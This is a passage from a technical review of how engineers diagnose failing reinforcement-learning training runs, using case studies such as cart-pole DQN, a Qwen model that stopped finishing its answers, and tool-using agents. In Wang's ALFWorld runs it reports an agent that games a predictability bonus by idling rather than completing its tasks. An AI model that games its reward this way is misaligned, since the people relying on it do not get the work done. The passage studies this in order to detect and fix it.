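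This matches what Brown and Young observed. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, values from the first stage persisted after the second, and a familiar feature made it harder to learn a new one. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on.

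An engineer with a single agent can't rely on this approach to predict its goal if that goal depends on the random seed. Brown and Young trained one agent per recipe, and their model makes one prediction for each recipe. The 100 agents that split between the green line and the yellow gem all had the same recipe, so a model of this kind would make the same prediction for each agent. At best it could predict how many would go for the line. To find out which ones, an engineer would have to put each agent in a maze with both objects.

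## Diagnosing a training run from several signals

Several signals together can rule out more faults than any one alone. For example, a fall in reward suggests different causes when gradients are near zero than when they are very large. But another signal helps only if the possible causes affect it differently. The logs of the colour agent and the position agent match in every signal, so tracking more of these signals would not distinguish the two agents.

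### A cart-pole agent that got worse

RLInspect's cart-pole run is a good test of this because Kalra and colleagues use all its panels to diagnose a single fault. The events they describe are:

| Episodes | What the panels show |
|---|---|
| From 650 | Confidence falls, the chosen actions change more between updates, and successive policies diverge more |
| About 650 to 670 | Performance drops and rewards become more volatile |
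| 666 to 672 | Gradients are almost zero |

Kalra and colleagues conclude that the vanishing gradient caused the drop in performance. The order of events does not support this, because the trouble began about 16 episodes before the gradients vanished. The gradients in one layer may have vanished earlier, but the paper does not report that. A near-zero gradient also normally leaves a network almost unchanged, so the chosen actions should have changed less, but they changed more.

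They attribute the pattern in the action panels to larger errors in the value estimates, which suggests a different cause. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error times the estimate's sensitivity to the parameters. Large errors and a near-zero gradient can therefore occur together only if that sensitivity is close to zero, as it is when many units are dead. Perhaps large errors caused large updates that killed the units. The vanishing gradient would then be a result of the fault, although it could still have delayed recovery.

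The panels are also less independent than they look. Confidence, action changes and policy divergence are all computed from the same action values in the same list of states, so a change in those values can change all three. Reward volatility and average reward both depend on how long the pole stays up.

Several other causes fit the log. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, link strong fluctuations in entropy to a high learning rate, and large policy changes between updates to new experience that differs from the old. They also list a wrongly updated target network as a cause of unstable learning. If the cart-pole agent is a standard DQN, an engineer could test these suspects as follows:

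| Suspected cause | How it could produce this log | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Updates too large | They disrupt the action values and then leave many units dead | Lower the learning rate |
| Unfamiliar experience | Training batches contain states that the agent hardly knows | Train only on experience stored before episode 640 |
| Badly timed learning targets | The target network copies the main network too often or too rarely | Change the copying interval |
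| Vanishing gradient | The network can't correct its errors | Use units that always pass back some gradient |

The second suspect has some support, since Kalra and colleagues' own plot of visited states suggests that the agent had explored too little.

### Rerunning from a checkpoint

To separate these causes, the engineer needs a checkpoint from before performance fell, such as one from episode 640, that includes the network, the optimizer's state and the stored experience. The engineer then trains several copies from that checkpoint, leaving some unchanged and making exactly one of the changes in the table to each of the others. If performance still starts to fall around episode 650 in copies whose gradients never vanish, the vanishing gradient did not start the fall. A separate restart from episode 672, with the dead units revived, would show whether the vanishing gradient delayed recovery.

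One rerun per change is not enough. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that five of eight agents collapsed, although the eight differed only in their random seeds. These agents learn a model of their surroundings, and the model's validation loss kept improving throughout the collapse. With one seed, the agent collapsed on one type of graphics card (final return −31.9) but did well on another (+157.6).

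If a run has a five in eight chance of collapsing, then even if the engineer's change does nothing, a single rerun will survive 37.5% of the time and five reruns will all survive 0.7% of the time. Reruns that start from a late checkpoint may vary less than complete runs, and the engineer can measure how much they vary by running copies without the change.

### A language model that stopped finishing its answers

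Yu and colleagues describe a much more sudden failure in their comparison of six training methods. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, and it stayed near zero afterwards. (Their results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, but the fall is almost total either way.)

The accuracy figures alone have many possible explanations. The model might have lost its mathematical ability, started to write nonsense, or solved problems without stating the answer, or the program that checks the answers might have broken. Two other measurements narrow down the possibilities. Responses had reached the length limit, and the share with a properly boxed final answer had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%.

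The checker only accepts boxed answers, so

accuracy = share of responses with a boxed answer × accuracy among those responses

At step 3,600, overall accuracy is the share of answers that are boxed times the accuracy on those answers, or 0.952 × 0.639 = 0.608. If accuracy on boxed answers had stayed at 63.9%, the fall in the boxed share to 1.0% would alone have reduced overall accuracy to 0.6%. The missing boxes therefore account for almost the whole fall. We cannot tell from these figures whether the model's mathematics also got worse, because only five of the 500 problems had boxed answers, and one of those was correct.

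Length and format show that the fault is at the end of the response, where the model fails to stop and give an answer. They don't show whether it instead repeats one sentence, checks its work endlessly or drifts into nonsense, but reading a few dozen responses would probably settle that. An engineer could also add the start of an answer box to the unfinished solutions and let the model fill it in. If the answers were correct about as often as before, the model could still do the mathematics.

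The cause in training is less clear. During the failure, most updates contained neither differences in reward nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Yu and colleagues suggest that once nearly every answer failed, training had almost nothing it could use to recover. That would explain why accuracy stayed at zero, but not why it fell. They call their interpretation diagnostic, not causal. Restarting several copies from step 3,600, some with Clip-Cov switched off and some with a higher length limit, would test whether Clip-Cov or the length limit triggered the failure.

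### Splitting a signal by context

Some faults don't show in averages. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes language-model agents that use external tools, such as search engines. Their average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed stable while a small share of tokens became increasingly extreme. Engineers saw the problem when they separated text written after a tool result from all other text.

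The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under a reference model. Tracking the 95th percentile of its absolute value separately for each kind of text can reveal changes that are hard to see in the whole batch. Suppose 10% of all tokens follow a tool result, and for a tenth of those the log-ratio rises from 0.2 to 2. The batch average rises by only 0.018, and the overall 95th percentile may not move, because the change affects only 1% of tokens. But among the tokens that follow a tool result, the 95th percentile is now 2.

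Those few tokens can make training unstable. A log-ratio of 2 means that the token is 7.4 times as likely under the model being trained as under the reference model, and the noise in the gradient grows with the square of that ratio, about 55. Microsoft's explanation is that tools return text unlike anything the model would write itself, and after such text the reference model gives very low probabilities to the tokens the model writes next.

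Microsoft's engineers reproduced the pattern in a small experiment with an open-weight model and suppressed it by restricting what the tools could return. This is better evidence than the curves alone because the engineers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But restricted tool results may be shorter or simpler, which could have helped in other ways, and Microsoft says it designed the experiments for clarity rather than statistical power. The split also shows only where the instability arises, not why an agent calls a tool or relies on what it returns.

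### One practitioner's entropy runs

Verma documents a longer sequence of alarms and attempted repairs in the 2026 casebook *What Broke & Why*. The evidence comes from one practitioner and a small set of machines, but it includes many failed runs of the kind papers tend to leave out.

The search agent went through five versions:

| Version | Change | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
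| 2 and 3 | Entropy bonus | Collapsed if the bonus was small, exploded if it was large |
| 4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Collapsed later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov | Declined slowly within a band |

Each version tries a different remedy, so comparing them reveals more about causes than a single log could. The entropy curves are weaker evidence because Verma interpolated them from a few logged values. The accuracy figures also needed correction because Verma had chosen checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 500 questions, the best scores on two datasets fell from 66.7% to 55.6% and from 41.7% to 35.0%, although version 5 was still the best.

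In four other runs, the number of search turns per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as this number exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, a threshold Verma calls a rule of thumb. The engineer can then use the checkpoint to test possible causes, even if the alarm doesn't identify one.

An early signal may be a symptom rather than a cause. For example, a mismatch between the software used for generation and the software used for training can appear while the gradient norm still looks normal. This mismatch may cause the later changes, as *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* suggests, or it may just be easier to detect early.

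Correcting a signal such as entropy does not guarantee that an agent will learn its task. In a coding agent trained by Verma, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. Verma added Clip-Cov and a small KL penalty for the next run, and entropy no longer collapsed. Verma acknowledges making several changes at once, so the comparison can't show which one helped. Four versions later, training was stable up to step 146, but the agent was still not learning to fix the software bugs it had been given.

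Verma treats low entropy alone as only a warning. The proposed rule stops a run immediately if there is a numerical failure. Otherwise, it stops the run only if entropy is low, rewards have almost stopped varying and held-out accuracy is no longer improving.

### From an alarm to a tested cause

These cases suggest a five-step procedure. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides an unusually complete example. Wang trained Qwen models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The agent received a reward for completing a task, plus a small bonus when its predictions of what it would observe next became more accurate.

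| Step | What the engineer does | In Wang's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Notices an unusual pattern in the signals | Entropy has fallen, predictions are at least 95% accurate, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length |
| Localization | Finds the states, tokens or groups where it arises | Groups of attempts that all failed the task |
| Reading the behaviour | Looks at what the agent does there | It uses all 50 steps, predicts perfectly and never completes the task |
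| Hypothesis | Proposes a cause that predicts something new | GRPO turns tiny differences in the bonus into large advantages |
| Intervention | Changes only that cause | Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the agent completes 51.6% of tasks instead of almost none |

The hypothesis follows from GRPO's formula. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail and their bonuses are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would be the same if the bonuses were a tenth as large. Wang's software calculates advantages over all the steps of the four attempts, which allows larger values. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

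If the hypothesis is right, a smaller bonus should not help either, and the agent collapsed at all three bonus sizes Wang tried, which spanned a tenfold range. Leaving the failed groups out of the updates prevented the collapse too, though the agent then completed only 39.6% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained with no bonus. Most of these figures come from one run each, but the difference between almost 0% and 51.6% is far too large to be noise in the evaluation. Together, these results are strong evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse.

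The timing of an intervention also matters. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after an agent had collapsed, the agent completed no tasks at any of the next 11 checkpoints. An engineer who tried only this would have wrongly concluded that the division did not cause the collapse.

The alarm worked well in these experiments. Wang set its thresholds using four collapses, and it then gave 73, 53 and 13 steps' warning of three others, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. But two of its three conditions also describe the finished collapse, so it partly detects the early stages of a known failure. It would probably miss a different collapse that Wang found in a larger model, where episodes did not run to the maximum length. In another run, entropy fell to 0.04, which on its own looked like a collapse, but the success rate then rose from 28% to 59% within a few steps.

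#### Where the claim becomes one about decisions

A diagnosis moves from training health to the agent's decisions when its hypothesis concerns what the trained agent's choices depend on. The hypothesis that the division caused the collapse is only about training, and retraining without the division tests it. But suppose the hypothesis is that the agent stays where it is because it can predict what it will see there. Retraining does not settle this, because the bonus may have taught the agent to seek predictable surroundings, or merely to repeat a few actions that used to earn the bonus.

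To distinguish an agent that seeks predictability from one with a fixed habit, an engineer would have to change the agent's surroundings without changing its parameters. If the familiar room became unpredictable and a predictable one was available nearby, the agent that seeks predictability should move, while the one with a fixed habit should carry on as before. This is the same kind of intervention as moving the bricks in Breakout, and the training signals that prompted the concern can't substitute for it.

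Reading an agent's behaviour often produces a hypothesis, but it should not count as a test of one. Verma logs every search query, the documents it returned and whether the answer used them. Most errors came from failed searches on one dataset and from picking out the answer imprecisely on another. These records show where an attempt went wrong, which is enough to choose a repair, but not which words in the question led the agent to a bad query.

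### Whether dashboards help people

The best evidence that monitoring tools help people find faults comes from RLExplorer, a tool by Bouchoucha and colleagues. It checks a training run against a list of rules and, if the run breaks one, prints a warning with likely causes. For example, it warns if the KL divergence between two successive policies exceeds 0.1 on a fixed batch of states.

In its first test, on 11 faulty programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, RLExplorer correctly diagnosed 10 of the 12 known faults, such as missing exploration or a target network that updated too rarely. One of the two faults it missed was an error in calculating discounted rewards. RLExplorer warned that uncertainty was not falling and that rewards were far below the maximum, but it did not identify the faulty calculation.

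Nine of the 11 programs used the cart-pole task and ten used DQN or a close relative, so the sample was narrow. RLExplorer often reported additional problems, which Bouchoucha and colleagues judged to be related to the main fault. But the posts don't list every fault in each program, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Researchers testing RLExplorer planted faults in a program and asked 15 practitioners to find them in one-hour sessions. The participants found 3.6 times as many faults with RLExplorer as by manual debugging. This is encouraging, although the sample is small and the researchers chose the faults. The result also suggests that automatic warnings with explanations may help more than curves that people have to interpret themselves.

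Of RLExplorer, RLInspect and Vizarel, only RLExplorer has a reported test with users. Kalra and colleagues report no user study of RLInspect, and Deshpande and colleagues support Vizarel with a worked example. *AutoDOViz* (2023) lists six more visual tools for reinforcement learning but doesn't count how many have been tested with users, and there seems to be no published count for the field. Some of the six do more than display a log. DRLIVE, for instance, lets users alter an agent's inputs, so it can be used for the kind of test that a claim about the agent's decisions requires.

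Finding a planted bug is also a different skill from predicting what an agent will do. The studies of reward bars and saliency maps did ask people to predict actions, with mixed results, but those displays explain individual choices and are not training curves. A direct test of a training dashboard would show two groups videos of the agent, give only one group the dashboard, and ask both to predict the agent's actions in situations neither had seen.
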